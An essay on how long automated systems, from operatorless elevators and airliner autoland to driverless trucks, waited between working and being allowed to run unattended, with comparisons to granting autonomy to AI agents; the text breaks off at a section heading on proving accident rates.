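# When Automation Worked Long Before It Was Allowed to Work Alone: Historical Cases and What They Imply for AI Agents

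## How to measure the delay between a working machine and its unattended use

Automation transfers a task from a person to a machine. The transfer often happens in two steps: for a time the machine does the work while somebody stands by to take over, and only later does it work alone. The stretch in between can last months or decades. Elevators, airliner landings, metro and main-line trains, trading floors, automated sedation for colonoscopy and radiology software have all been through it or are in it still, and although people remember long delays better than short ones, these cases offer some guide to whether AI agents will wait in the same way. (An AI agent is a software system, built on an AI model, that carries out a task over many steps by using tools.)

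Self-driving trucks are now in the period between working and being left unattended. In the spring of 2025, the developer Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody driving, but within weeks it put a person back in the driver's seat. *Updating Our Driverless Operations* (Urmson, 2025), by Aurora's chief executive, explains that the truck maker Paccar asked for this because its vehicles contained certain prototype parts. After 2.7 million tests, Urmson was confident that safety did not require an observer, who would not operate the truck anyway. Urmson had a service to sell, and Paccar knew its own parts. Transport Topics' *Paccar leaves drivers in autonomous trucks for now* (2026) reports that Paccar's chief executive still had no plans in July 2026 to take the driver out, although Aurora was by then running another maker's tractors, fitted with a second generation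 of its system, with no human in the cab. Whether a truck had a person in the front seat therefore depended in good part on who had built it.

Anthropic found a similar pattern in how its own staff used its coding agent, Claude Code, between August and December 2025. The agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled, and human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The company inferred a "deployment overhang", meaning that the models could handle more autonomy than they exercised in practice. Staff clearly gave the agent more independence as it improved, but measuring how far they lagged behind its abilities is harder and requires establishing some dates.

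### Three dates and a lag

Writers on technical change customarily distinguish invention, innovation and diffusion, as Grubler notes. Delays to unattended work call for slightly different markers:

1. The capability date is the year a machine could do the whole job, in the conditions the job normally involves, without a person. It often falls much later than the first demonstration.
2. The permission date is the year those with authority over the work first let the machine do it unattended. The authority may be a regulator, an owner, an employer or the parties to a union agreement.
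3. The adoption date is the year unattended use became the usual practice.

The lag is the time from the capability date to either the permission date or the adoption date, and readers can't interpret a figure for it without knowing which end date was used.

The length of the delay depends on which dates are compared. Suppose a machine's makers demonstrate it in year 0, but it can't handle difficult cases, and engineers need until year 30 to make it do the whole job. A regulator allows unattended use in year 35, and most owners run it unattended by year 45. The delay from demonstration to common unattended use is 45 years. Counted from year 30, when the machine could do the whole job, the delay is 5 years to permission or 15 years to common unattended use. Engineers spent 30 of the 45 years making the machine work, so treating the whole period as resistance to automation would be misleading.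 Regulation can account for at most 5 years, and the 10 years after permission need another explanation.

Medical researchers have run into this problem. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) reviewed 23 papers on how long research takes to reach patients and found that few were comparable. Three estimates agreed on 17 years, a figure often repeated in the field, but they covered different stretches of the process. For American drugs, one study counted 11.5 years from chemical synthesis to approval, and another counted about 8 years from clinical testing to approval. Only one study in the review followed an idea as far as its implementation in practice.

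*Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) traces how AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, replaced the operators who connected calls by hand. Mechanical switching dates from March 1889. AT&T installed its first dial telephones in November 1919 and retired its last manual exchange, on Santa Catalina Island off California, in June 1978. The delay was about 90 years counted from the invention, or nearly 60 counted from AT&T's first installation. Neither figure is a lag in the sense above, because the longer one starts at the invention and both end when AT&T replaced the very last of its manual exchanges.

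### Supervised and unattended operation

In supervised operation, the machine does the work while a person watches and can take over. In unattended operation, no person, on site or watching remotely, has the duty to step in. SAE International, an engineering standards body, draws much the same line with its six levels of driving automation. Heavy Duty Trucking's *SAE International Clarifies Levels of Driving Automation in New Chart* divides the levels into technologies that need human supervision and those that don't.

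A trip counts as unattended if nobody aboard has a duty to drive or to supervise the driving, even if someone is riding along. Heavy Duty Trucking reported that on some trips with Aurora's newer trucks, a member of the roadside assistance team may ride in the rear seat with neither duty, so those trips qualify. *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (Heavy Duty Trucking, 2026) reported that by September 2026, trucks from Kodiak, another developer, were completing the run between the two cities without the safety observer taking control. Those runs still count as supervised because the safety observer remained aboard, though Kodiak planned to remove that person by the end of the year. Aurora's front-seat observer of 2025 is harder to classify, because Urmson insisted that the system kept every driving task, while Transport Topics described the change as renewed oversight in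 the cab.

A person supervising a machine may be a weaker safeguard than people assume. Bainbridge (1983) observed in *Ironies of Automation* that the designer who automates a plant leaves the operator to watch the machine and to do whatever the designer could not work out how to automate. Yet even a highly motivated person cannot keep watch for more than about half an hour over a display on which almost nothing happens. Manual skill also decays without practice, and the operator has to take over when something has already gone wrong, which takes more skill than usual.

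Supervision also makes the capability date harder to determine. The machine looks more reliable than it is if the supervisor catches its errors, and less reliable if the supervisor takes over needlessly. Even without supervision effects, a record with no failures only puts an upper limit on the failure rate. If a machine completes n jobs in a row without failing, and each job has the same independent chance of failure, then at 95 percent confidence that chance is below roughly 3/n. A thousand jobs without a failure could still mean a rate of about 3 failures per thousand, which is acceptable for sorting mail but far too high for landing aircraft. A machine can therefore pass its capability date some years before anyone can know it has, and part of what looks like distrust may be the time it takes to collect the evidence.

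People who write about AI agents have also begun to separate what a system can do from what it is allowed to do. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades autonomy by the user's role, from operator to observer, and argues that designers can set it independently of the agent's capability. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), written at the oil company ExxonMobil, uses one scale for what an agent can do and another for what the company allows. Capability limits permission, but permission may be much lower, just as a competent employee may still need a signature. The important step on the permission scale is from the third level to the fourth. At the third, a human supervises the agent, and its actions need approval, a way to undo them or some other means of limiting harm. At the fourth, people set goals and limits in advance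 but don't approve individual steps. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay at the third level or below.

### What holds a capable machine back

Suppose a machine really can do the whole job. Four things may still keep a person beside it.

The people who would use a working machine may not trust it. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators switched the process to manual. The public may also distrust a high-risk system with no human in it, and refuse to accept it.

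Rules and liability are another obstacle to unattended use. A law may require a person to attend the machine, or make the owner so liable for accidents that keeping an attendant seems prudent. Zheng and colleagues argue that no agent should have more autonomy than the organization is prepared to answer for.

Labor agreements can specify who does a task or how many people must be present. Unions also challenge regulations in court. When California began permitting tests of heavy autonomous trucks in August 2026, the Teamsters, the union that represents many American truck drivers, sued the state's motor vehicle department over the regulations, according to *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules* (Lockridge, 2026).

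Another part of the delay comes from the cost of replacing equipment and reorganizing work around it, as happened at AT&T. Feigenbaum and Gross chose the company partly because many of the usual explanations for slow adoption don't apply to it. It had capital and scale, understood automatic switching well, and made its own equipment. But operators were more than half its workforce in the 1920s, and the way they connected calls had shaped its prices, billing, plant and dealings with customers, so replacing them meant changing nearly everything else. The machines were also worth their cost only in large markets, where connecting calls was most complex. An exchange with 100 subscribers has 4,950 possible pairs to connect, and one with 100,000 has about five billion. Small towns had little to gain from automatic switching, so they got it later.

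Another possible explanation, which rivals all four of these, is that the machine could not yet do the whole job. *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology* (Gross, 2017) cites a 1922 survey that found early tractors usable for 77 percent of field operations in common grains but only 38 percent in row crops such as corn, where they sat too low to pass over the growing plants. Using a tractor for that 38 percent saved a corn farmer almost nothing, because the remaining corn work needed four to six horses and the whole farm could run on five or six. The farmer still had to feed the horses. Similarly, automating nine-tenths of a task saves little if a person must stay to do the rest.

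### How to tell the explanations apart

Slow spread alone is weak evidence for any particular explanation of the delay. Manuelli and Seshadri's *Frictionless Technology Diffusion* cites a study of 265 innovations which found that most took between 15 and 30 years to go from 10 to 90 percent of their full spread, so twenty years is ordinary. Researchers can distinguish between explanations by looking at where unattended use came first and what changed just before it spread.

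If a rule was the obstacle, unattended use should spread soon after the rule is lifted, and should already be common in places that never had it. Oregon, which long required attendants to pump gasoline, offers a loose parallel, since there the customer takes over the work. The state allowed self-service at all hours in its rural counties some years before its cities, and OPB's *Self-serve gas will be legal in Oregon when governor signs bill* (2023) reports that attendants were already less common in those counties by 2023. This is consistent with the rule having been the obstacle, but rural stations had pushed for the change because they were short of staff, and a shortage reduces the number of attendants whatever the law requires. Only counts of attendants from before and after the change could separate the two effects.

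If a labor agreement caused the delay, the delay should end when the contract expires or the parties agree on a new one, and employers outside the contract should run the machine unattended first. If cost caused it, new sites should open without staff while old ones keep theirs, and large sites should convert before small ones, as the telephone exchanges did.

If use follows technical improvement job by job, that is evidence that missing capability caused the delay. Gross found this pattern with tractors. From 1925 to 1930 they spread faster in counties with more wheat, and the amount of corn made no difference. In 1925 International Harvester introduced the Farmall, a tractor with high clearance and adjustable wheels that could work in row crops, and competitors soon copied it. In the 1930s the corn counties led instead. Olmstead and Rhode, in *The Diffusion of the Tractor in American Agriculture*,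 likewise attribute the long period when farms used both horses and tractors largely to the technical limits of early models.

The tractor is well studied, but the reason it spread slowly is still disputed. The historian Sally Clarke calculated that only about half the Corn Belt farms large enough to profit from a tractor owned one in 1929, and blamed poor access to credit. Manuelli and Seshadri reproduce the slow spread in a model with no obstacles to adoption, because tractors kept improving and horses, which need more labor, stayed competitive until farm wages doubled in the 1940s. If they are right, farmers had good economic reasons to wait. Similarly, employers may have good economic reasons to keep someone watching a machine when wages for that work are low.

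Distrust is the hardest explanation to establish, because people who distrust a machine generally say that it isn't good enough. According to the Richmond Fed, Bell's managers believed that automation could not match the flexibility and service of human operators. That belief may have been prejudice or an accurate view of the switches then available. Stronger evidence of distrust would be people refusing a machine that had been shown to do the whole job, legally and at a lower cost. If they later accepted it without any technical change, distrust would be the likely explanation.

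### Permission is not use

A machine can be legal and still go unused. Regulation, if anything, rewarded AT&T for investing in automatic switches, yet many of its exchanges went without them for decades. A machine can also do nearly all the work at every site without ever running unattended. A survey of how many sites have the machine would then show complete success even though unattended use has not begun.

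A machine may also get permission to work alone on some jobs before others. Kodiak's system drives trucks with empty cabs on private roads in the Permian Basin, an oil region of Texas and New Mexico, while its highway trucks carry an observer. Private-road and interstate hauling are better treated as two jobs, each with its own three dates. If a job is narrow enough, a machine may even get permission to do it alone before it can manage the wider one. Zheng and colleagues allow for an agent with modest abilities and considerable freedom within a tight boundary.

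Some permissions don't remove the need for a person on site. Since 2023, gas stations in Oregon's populous counties have been allowed to make up to half their pumps self-service. Under the rules in the State of Oregon's *Self Serve Fueling*, the remaining pumps must have attended service, the price must be the same at both, and customers may serve themselves only during hours when an attendant is available. The station owner must therefore still pay an attendant.

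## Elevators without operators

The automatic elevator is the usual example of a machine that could work alone long before people would let it. *Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism*, an NPR report by Henn, presents the story as a lesson for the makers of self-driving cars. In Henn's account, driverless elevators existed by 1900, but people took more than fifty years to trust them. At first, people who found no operator inside walked back out. After New York's operators went on strike in 1945, building owners demanded a change, and the industry won the public over with advertisements, a recorded voice, a stop button and a telephone.

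Henn's main source was Lee Gray, a historian of the elevator. But Gray's *The History of Operatorless Elevators*, a series in the trade magazine Elevator World, describes the machinery in detail, and those details support a different reading. The operatorless elevator of 1900 could carry a family up and down a house, but it could not have handled the morning rush in an office tower. Engineers needed most of the next fifty years to build one that could.

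### What the operator did

Operators of early electric elevators controlled when the car started and stopped, which direction it went, and how quickly it sped up and slowed down. Stopping the car level with the landing took skill. Operators also worked the doors by hand, and Gray told Henn of businessmen who jumped the gap into a departing car. If one tripped and lay half in and half out, the operator had no time to stop.

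The rest of the job was managing people. Operators could skip floors when the car was full, and in department stores they called out what each floor sold. In an undated advertisement, the manufacturer Otis told owners of busy buildings that they needed full-time attendants to prevent overcrowding and get people on and off promptly. Before a car in such a building could run unattended, either the machine or the riders had to take over these tasks.

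### One call at a time

Push-button control dates from 1886, when the Boston engineer John H. Clark applied to patent an elevator that moved for as long as somebody held a button down. Andrew Coyle's 1891 design needed only one press. The car had a button for each floor, and a metal band that copied the car's travel on a smaller scale cut the circuit when the car reached the chosen floor. Coyle also put a switch under the car's floor, so that a passenger's weight disabled the call buttons on the landings. As a result, according to Elevator World, the elevator could serve only one passenger or group at a time. Cyprien Mailloux, who patented a rival system in 1895, intended it for private residences and clubhouses.

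Otis sold a fully automatic elevator for private residences from 1898. Its engineer John Ihlder had designed a rotating drum that tracked the car's position, slowed the car before the landing and stopped it there. An open door anywhere broke the circuit and held the car still. A committee of Philadelphia's Franklin Institute tested one in 1902 and recommended it for a medal. According to the committee's report, quoted in Elevator World, a house was harder to design for than it might seem, because the riders had no training and nobody nearby to correct their mistakes. The machine therefore had to handle every combination of buttons and doors, whereas in a busy public building the designer could leave much to the operator's judgment.

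The elevator handled one call at a time and could not respond to another until the rider had finished. The rider pressed a button to call the car, opened the doors, got in, closed them, pressed the button for a floor, opened the doors on arrival, got out and closed them again. The car also had to run fairly slowly to stop level with the landing. If each trip took a minute, including the time spent on the doors, the car could answer at most 60 calls an hour, and fewer if it had to travel empty to pick people up. That is enough for a family or a small apartment house, but far too few for an office building where several hundred people arrive in the same half hour.

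Some busier buildings used a compromise called dual control. A switch changed the elevator from operator control to push buttons, so one part-time operator could run it during the morning, noon and evening rushes and riders could run it themselves the rest of the day. This counts against the theory that distrust kept the operator in the car, because many of the same people must have ridden with an operator at nine and without one at ten, when fewer people were waiting.

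### Collecting the calls

In the early 1920s engineers solved the leveling problem. As a fast car neared a landing, its main motor cut out and a smaller motor brought it exactly level. In 1925 three Otis engineers, David Lindquist, Edward Dunn and David Larson, filed patents for what became known as collective control.

A collective elevator stored every call with its direction. If a rider started down from the eighth floor while people on the third and fifth floors were waiting to go down and someone on the sixth wanted to go up, the car stopped at five and then at three, regardless of which button was pressed first, and left the caller on six for its next trip up. People going the same way therefore shared a car. In a building with several cars, only one stopped for each call, and the others came into use as demand grew. If a car stopped for a call and nobody was there, it waited a few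 seconds and moved on.

The Otis team designed one version for use with an operator and one without. In the first, the car stopped by itself, and the operator pressed the floor buttons, worked the doors and started the car. The operator's panel also had switches for passing floors without stopping, running at half speed and moving with the doors open in a fire, as well as a handwheel for reversing direction. Elevator World takes this crowded panel as a sign that the inventors were reluctant to remove the operator, particularly from large buildings. They may well have been, but some of those controls were necessary, and the version without an operator had no substitute for them. With nobody aboard to work the non-stop switch, a full car would keep stopping at every floor where somebody had called it.

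Doors were another weakness. The patent for the operatorless version included a floor that sensed the rider's weight and closed the shaft door once the rider had shut the car door. In the elevators Otis sold, riders still opened and closed the doors themselves, following the same eight steps as in 1900, and a door left open stranded the car for everybody. Power doors were available by the mid-1920s, but Otis fitted them to the cars with operators. Gray suspects these doors were still too crude to be safe without an operator. For whatever reason, owners of high-traffic buildings typically did not use the operatorless version.

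Apartment houses were the natural market for the automatic elevator, where it could save owners the cost of operators. In 1927 J. G. Morgan of Otis estimated that two elevators running around the clock needed four operators, at a cost of about $4,000 a year. A 1926 trade article added that an automatic elevator "never loafs in the hallways". In another undated advertisement, Otis called attendants seldom necessary in apartment houses and promised that the savings would pay for the elevators in a few years. Owners of office towers had more elevators and more operators, so they stood to save more. They still paid operators for another quarter of a century, which suggests that they had no adequate replacement.

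### The busy office building

Otis offered a replacement in 1950. Its new electronic doors had a detection zone from the floor to shoulder height and reversed before touching a passenger, according to an advertisement by Otis (1960) that repeats the original announcement. In the same year the company installed its Autotronic system, which coordinated a group of cars without attendants. The Atlantic Refining Company's building in Dallas was the first new office building to have it. The California Company Building in New Orleans opened with four such cars a few months later, in October, according to the Southeastern Architectural Archive's *NEW* (2011). When one car left the ground floor there, another started down from the top to replace it.

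An Otis system in an insurance company's building in Evanston, Illinois, also adapted to the time of day, making as many upward trips as possible in the morning and concentrating on downward trips at quitting time. Time's *Goods & Services* reported Otis's claim that this made self-service practical in busy office buildings for the first time. Otis had a commercial reason to call its product new, but it was also conceding that the operatorless elevators it had sold for half a century were inadequate for such buildings.

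The capability date for a busy office tower is therefore about 1950, though there are reasons to put it earlier or later. New York's 1938 building code already defined collective control and power doors that opened on arrival and closed automatically, so engineers might have combined them sooner, but they had few new buildings in which to try. In New Orleans, hardly anyone had built commercial offices in the two decades before the California Company Building.

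Some people in the trade, however, thought the machines of 1950 were not ready. In a patent application that May, Otis construction supervisor Joshua Shirley argued that operatorless elevators were impractical where office traffic was heavy. He wanted to move the operators to a console on the first floor, where they would watch each car by closed-circuit television, ask passengers for their floors and press the buttons for them. Charles Lerch, who had left Otis to start a business in Chicago, argued in a 1953 patent application that weighing a car was not a reliable way to detect when it was full, because passengers vary so much in weight. He proposed a floor of spring-mounted panels that measured the remaining standing room. Elevator World's *1950s Innovations in Elevator Cab Design* describes both inventions. If Lerch was right, the first automatic office elevators still stopped for people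 they had no room to carry. That would have been a nuisance, but hardly a reason to keep an operator in every car.

Whichever date we use, most of the fifty years in the popular story came before it. During those years, office buildings lacked an elevator that could do the job without an operator.

### What the law required

New York City's building code did not require operators to stay in automatic elevators after 1950. *Article 14. Elevators*, part of the city's 1938 code, required a competent operator at least eighteen years old for every powered passenger elevator except "automatic operation and continuous pressure elevators". (Continuous pressure elevators move only while somebody holds a button.) The definition of automatic operation covered both the older single-call type and collective control, and it set no limit on the height of the building or the number of people using the elevator.

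The exemption did not cover the kind of elevator that Otis recommended for busy buildings. Under what the code called signal operation, the car stopped by itself at the floors people had selected, but only a switch or button inside the car could start it. The code required an operator for such a car because the car needed one to run. An owner could avoid this requirement only by buying different controls. New York City's *Section 27-1005*, from a later code, keeps the same exemption.

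The code allowed other laws to override it, and other cities had their own codes. But in New York the permission date was no later than 1938, at least twelve years before the capability date for an office tower, so regulation cannot explain any of the delay there.

### Did people refuse to ride?

By the early 1950s, New York owners could buy an automatic elevator that was legal and saved wages, so if distrust mattered, it should have shown by then. There is some evidence that it did. In 1954 The New Yorker reported that the public was still wary of self-service elevators. Most elevators going into large new buildings were automatic, the magazine said, but operators would run them until the owners were convinced that tenants were brave enough to press the buttons themselves. Elevator World's *Talking Elevators* reprints the passage.

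The New Yorker's remark is better evidence than Henn's account of people who walked out, which gives neither a place nor a number. Keeping an operator in a car that doesn't need one until the tenants get used to it is a clear case of keeping a person on for the sake of trust. But the magazine was describing what owners meant to do, and one remark can't establish how many of them did it or whether the operators stayed for a month or for years.

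The magazine was describing the new National Distillers Building in New York, where Westinghouse had installed ten automatic elevators, one of which talked. A recorded voice asked passengers to press the button for their floor, told them to let go of the door and, if somebody had pressed the red emergency button, explained how to release it. Otis introduced a competing system, Elevoice, in June 1955. One of the standard Westinghouse messages, plainly meant for frightened people, told riders to be calm because a protective device was in operation. Most of the others gave instructions, announced floors or hurried people along, as operators had always done. Engineering News-Record described the Otis device as a way to eliminate confusion, and people who have never run an elevator may well hesitate in front of the buttons without being afraid of the machine.

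The stop button and the reassuring advertisements are even weaker evidence, because both predate the 1945 strike by decades. Henn's account places both after the strike, but Otis's January 1902 brochure for its residential elevator shows a stop button on the panel and includes a drawing of a small girl on tiptoe reaching for the controls. They may have comforted office workers in the 1950s, but they cannot explain why unattended elevators spread then and not earlier. The two-way speaker that let a passenger talk to an engineer is a better candidate, since it restored some of the help that the operator had given.

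Operators had also protected passengers from one another. Realtime1960s' *Elevator Man Headed for Extinction*, a November 1963 news report, describes young women in New York who would not board an elevator until half a dozen people were in it. Some newer buildings put television cameras in their elevators for the doorman to watch. No police figures showed that crime had risen. Automation caused this fear, but the fear had little to do with whether the machine worked, and owners kept removing operators despite it.

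Elevator World's *The Same as It Was* gives two reasons why operators remained as elevators became more automatic: they still had essential work to do, and they made passengers feel secure. In office buildings, the need for their work mostly explains why they stayed until about 1950, and passengers' sense of security can explain why they stayed for some of the years after that.

### The strike of 1945

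On September 24, 1945, about 11,000 elevator operators and maintenance workers walked out of 975 Manhattan office buildings during the morning rush, and thousands of office workers took the stairs, according to *Liftmen Strike* (1945) in New Zealand's Timaru Herald. By the end of the second day, the strike had reached 2,000 business buildings. An estimated 250,000 clothing workers were idle because they would not cross the picket lines or climb the stairs, according to the Timaru Herald's *Commercial Life Paralysed* (1945). Both sides had accepted arbitration by the fifth day, the paper's *Lift Workers' Strike* (1945) reported. *Our History*, by the operators' union, 32BJ SEIU, says the strike lasted six days and kept about 1.5 million New Yorkers from work.

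Owners probably noticed that an operators' strike couldn't stop an elevator that ran itself. Otis used this point to sell collective control, which it advertised as free of "personnel troubles". The first automatic office elevators appeared five years later, which is about how long a manufacturer might be expected to spend on a new system.

The evidence that the strike was the main cause is weaker than the timing suggests. The first two new office buildings with Autotronic elevators were in Dallas and New Orleans, although the strike had brought New York to a standstill. Operators had also struck in about 400 buildings in New York's garment district in 1934, and again in 1936, but neither strike brought automatic elevators to office towers. The 1945 strike ended with a ten-year peace agreement, which should have made another strike less of a threat just as the new elevators came on the market.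 Parziale (2021), in a thesis on this strike and a dockworkers' strike of the same period, describes a different response from employers, who with their allies secured the Taft-Hartley Act, which restricted sympathy strikes and other joint action by unions.

New construction and wages explain more. According to Time, the Otis system cost only 2½ percent more to install than elevators with operators. Anyone putting up an office building in the 1950s could therefore avoid paying operators' wages for as long as the building stood by spending slightly more on its elevators. Converting an older building cost much more. In late 1963 the Empire State Building was about to start converting 58 of its 74 elevators for $2 million, or roughly $34,500 each. Its managers expected to recover the money within five years by dismissing 65 of their 100 operators, which works out to a saving of about $6,150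 a year for each job.

This gap between new buildings and old ones suggests that cost was one cause of the delay after 1950. The strike may have made owners more eager to buy, and the union probably strengthened the case for automation even in years without strikes by pushing up pay. But owners had wanted to save operators' wages since the 1920s, and could not do so in an office tower until 1950. A count of new elevators by city and year would test the strike's influence. If the strike mattered a great deal, New York should have converted faster than cities with similar wages and as much new building.

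### How quickly the operators went

The operators a Philadelphia reporter interviewed in December 1952 expected to keep their jobs for many years, and were more annoyed by people who pressed the up button when they wanted to go down than by automation. According to Thomas Shortman, the president of a building workers' union, the number of operators in New York fell from 35,000 in 1950 to 10,000 in 1963. He expected the occupation to vanish from the city within another decade.

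The number of operators is only a rough guide to how many elevators ran without them, but a fall this large suggests that New York adopted operatorless elevators around 1960, about ten years after the technology was ready. Old equipment could explain much of that delay, even if every tenant had been willing to press the buttons from the start.

Few occupations have disappeared because of automation. *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (Bessen, 2016) followed the 271 detailed occupations of the 1950 American census to 2010 and examined every one that had since been renamed or merged into a broader category. Some, such as boardinghouse keepers, had disappeared because people no longer wanted the service, and others, such as telegraph operators, because a different technology had made them obsolete. Elevator operators were the only occupation whose disappearance Bessen could attribute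 largely to automation.

The finding covers only occupations that vanished altogether, and over the same sixty years machines took over large parts of many others. Census classifications also merge occupations that become small, so one can disappear from the list while a few people still do the work. Henn found that a handful of elevator operators were still working in New York. The comparison also starts in 1950, so it leaves out the half century in which elevators could run unattended in houses but not in office towers.

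It is also unclear whether the elevator is a pure case of automation. Bessen does not count airline ticket kiosks as automation, because they pass the agent's work on to the traveler. Automatic elevators took over the steering, leveling and doors, but they likewise passed a little of the operator's work on to passengers, who now press the buttons.

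## Automatic landing of airliners

Most of New York's elevator operators had gone within fifteen years of the first automatic office elevators, but airline pilots still fly nearly all landings by hand more than sixty years after an airliner first landed itself with passengers aboard. Autoland flies an aircraft through the final approach and touchdown automatically. Its rare use has more to do with its purpose than with distrust. Engineers designed it for fog, with a crew in the cockpit to set it up, watch it and abandon the landing if necessary. In clear weather it saves an airline almost nothing, because the pilots are there anyway.

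### How an aircraft lands itself

An automatic landing begins several miles out, when the autopilot picks up two radio beams from the runway's instrument landing system (ILS). The localizer beam marks the runway centerline, and the glideslope beam marks a descent path of about three degrees. The autopilot steers to keep the aircraft on both, and an automatic throttle holds the speed.

The glideslope is not precise enough near the ground to land on, so the system relies on a radio altimeter, which measures height by bouncing radio waves off the surface below. An airliner approaching at 140 knots descends about 12 feet per second, which is too fast for touchdown. The FAA circular *Airworthiness Approval of Airborne Systems used for Takeoff, Precision Approach, Landing* takes 10 feet per second as the usual structural limit. At around 50 feet, the autopilot therefore raises the nose and the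 throttles close, a maneuver known as the flare. A common rule makes the sink rate proportional to the remaining height, so an aircraft sinking at 12 feet per second at 50 feet would sink at 6 feet per second at 25 feet. Designers aim the curve slightly below the runway because the aircraft would otherwise never quite reach it.

In a crosswind, the aircraft approaches with its nose pointing partly into the wind. This keeps its path straight but would drag the tires sideways at touchdown, so just before landing the system swings the nose into line with the runway or lowers the upwind wing, as a pilot would. After touchdown, the system lowers the nosewheel and follows the localizer along the runway. The rudder loses its effect as the aircraft slows, and either nosewheel steering or the pilot has to take over. The pilot then taxis to the gate.

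### Why fog calls for a spare autopilot

A pilot watching an automatic landing in clear weather can see the runway and take over if the autopilot fails. In Category III, the class of instrument landing made in the lowest visibility, the pilot may be unable to do either. This category covers approaches in which the crew may descend below 100 feet before having to see the runway, or never have to see it, and approaches with less than 1,000 feet of visibility along the runway. If the autopilot fails at 50 feet in fog that hides the runway, the pilot has about four seconds before touchdown. The crew can still apply power and climb away (a go-around), but an aircraft that low may touch the runway first.

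Engineers distinguish between fail-passive and fail-operational systems. If a fail-passive system breaks, it disconnects without disturbing the flight path and leaves the pilot with a stable aircraft. A fail-operational system can complete the landing after any single failure. Regulators at first expected fail-operational equipment for all Category III landings. They later accepted fail-passive equipment for some of them, provided the pilot sees the runway by a specified height.

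British manufacturers built two fail-operational designs in the 1960s. The Hawker Siddeley Trident had three autopilot channels with no common parts, and the system cut out any channel that disagreed with the other two, according to *The development of Automatic Landing* (Easson, 2011), an account by a former researcher on the project. The Vickers VC10 had two autopilots, each with its own monitor, and the standby was meant to take over if the active one developed a fault. *Autoland Development for the VC10* (Lumsden) explains that the standby was often slightly out of step, and the jolt of the changeover made it disconnect too.

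A spare autopilot greatly reduces how reliable each autopilot must be. The FAA assesses failures of fail-operational systems over the descent from 200 feet to touchdown, which takes about 17 seconds. Suppose that any loss of the autopilot during this descent causes a crash, and that crashes must happen less than once in ten million landings. A single autopilot would need to run for about 47,000 hours between failures. With two independent autopilots and a perfect changeover, each would need to run for only about 15 hours, because both would have to fail in the same 17 seconds. Real equipment must be far more reliable than that, since the autopilots share some radio signals and the standby may already have a hidden fault. Even so, duplication makes the target achievable with ordinary electronics.

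### From first demonstration to routine fog landings

People called fog landings practicable long before airlines could rely on them. In 1930 F. W. Meredith told the Royal Aeronautical Society that air transport in fog was immediately possible, though with some risk, according to *Fog Landings for Airliners* (The Spectator, 1963). In early 1945 a Boeing 247D landed automatically at Defford, England, reportedly in complete darkness. It flew slowly and descended gently enough to fly straight onto the ground without a flare.

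Britain's Blind Landing Experimental Unit, a government research group formed in 1945 and 1946, set out to land large aircraft automatically. McManus's *Recent Progress in All-Weather Landing Techniques* credits the unit with showing that an extended standard autopilot, a radio altimeter and an automatic throttle were enough. The unit demonstrated the whole system on July 3, 1950, in a small transport, the Devon. The instrument landing system (ILS) of the time was too inaccurate to guide an aircraft all the way to the runway, so the unit used magnetic cables on the ground for the last part. The work then competed with other projects until 1954, when the Royal Air Force asked for automatic landing on its nuclear bombers.

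By October 1958 the unit had made more than 2,000 fully automatic landings, mainly in two types of aircraft. Its head, Charnley, reported in *Blind Landing* (1959) that they were much better than manual landings in good visibility, but he called safety and reliability the outstanding problem for civil aviation. His system had a single channel, so one failure could end the landing. The 2,000 landings were also too few to show that failures were rare enough. Even if all of them had gone perfectly, the failure rate could still have been 1.5 per thousand, by the rule of 3/n for a record without failures. At that rate, an airline making 100 landings a day would have about one failure a week.

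The Royal Air Force accepted autoland for its Vulcan bomber in 1961 but had little use for the system once submarines took over the nuclear role. Easson repeats a story about a retired airman who visited a Vulcan cockpit and asked about the autoland switches, only to hear from the pilot showing him around that nobody on the squadron knew what they were for.

Airlines needed ground equipment that any major airport could install, and aircraft that could survive a failure. New ILS antennas made the magnetic cables unnecessary by the early 1960s. The two British state airlines had placed contracts in 1959 for autoland on the Trident and the VC10. American officials preferred to help pilots land by hand, but changed their minds after British researchers fitted the automatic system to an American DC-7 in 1961. By 1965 the FAA had certified a system for automatic landings of the Boeing 707 in low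 visibility. *The Boeing/Bendix Automatic Landing System for the 707 Aircraft* (1965) describes that system.

On June 10, 1965, a Trident made the first automatic landing by an airliner in scheduled passenger service, according to the FAST Museum, an aviation museum in Farnborough. That November, the British aviation minister, Roy Jenkins, told Parliament that a completely automatic system needed more research before it could be certified, and that airlines were using the Trident's equipment only within certain visibility limits (Hansard, 1965). The museum dates the first truly blind landing in scheduled service to November 4, 1966.

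Approval for routine use came in stages. In 1968 the Trident qualified for Category II, which requires the pilot to see the runway before descending below a set height between 100 and 200 feet. France's Caravelle qualified for Category III a few months later. Its first passenger landing in Category III fog, on the French domestic airline Air Inter, is usually dated to January 9, 1969. The Trident qualified for the first level of Category III in 1972 and a more demanding one in 1975.

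Regulators do not seem to have held back a finished system. According to *Autolanding and Safety* (Mayes, 1968), the British rules for blind landing were still technical notes and working drafts in 1968 because the Air Registration Board, which certified aircraft, was reluctant to invent arbitrary rules for something so new. Mayes worked for the company that made the Trident's autopilot and had reason to complain of delay, but he described the Board's reluctance as a refusal to be bureaucratic. The equipment also still had faults. Both the Trident and the VC10 had "nuisance disconnects", in which the autopilot switched itself off for no good reason.

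The fate of automatic landing on the two aircraft depended heavily on the weather where they flew. The Trident served foggy European cities and had made more than 50,000 automatic landings in service by 1980. The VC10 flew largely to Africa and Asia, where fog was rarely a problem, and made only about 3,500 before its airline abandoned the system. Lumsden dates that decision to 1973 and blames the persistent disconnects, the cost and how rarely the airline needed autoland. The Trident had disconnects too, but its airline had good reason to pay to fix them. An engineer who worked on Tridents, replying to Easson, recalled that one gyroscope cost £3,000, about the price of a small house, and that the system saved many diversions to other airports.

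### Proving that an accident is rare enough

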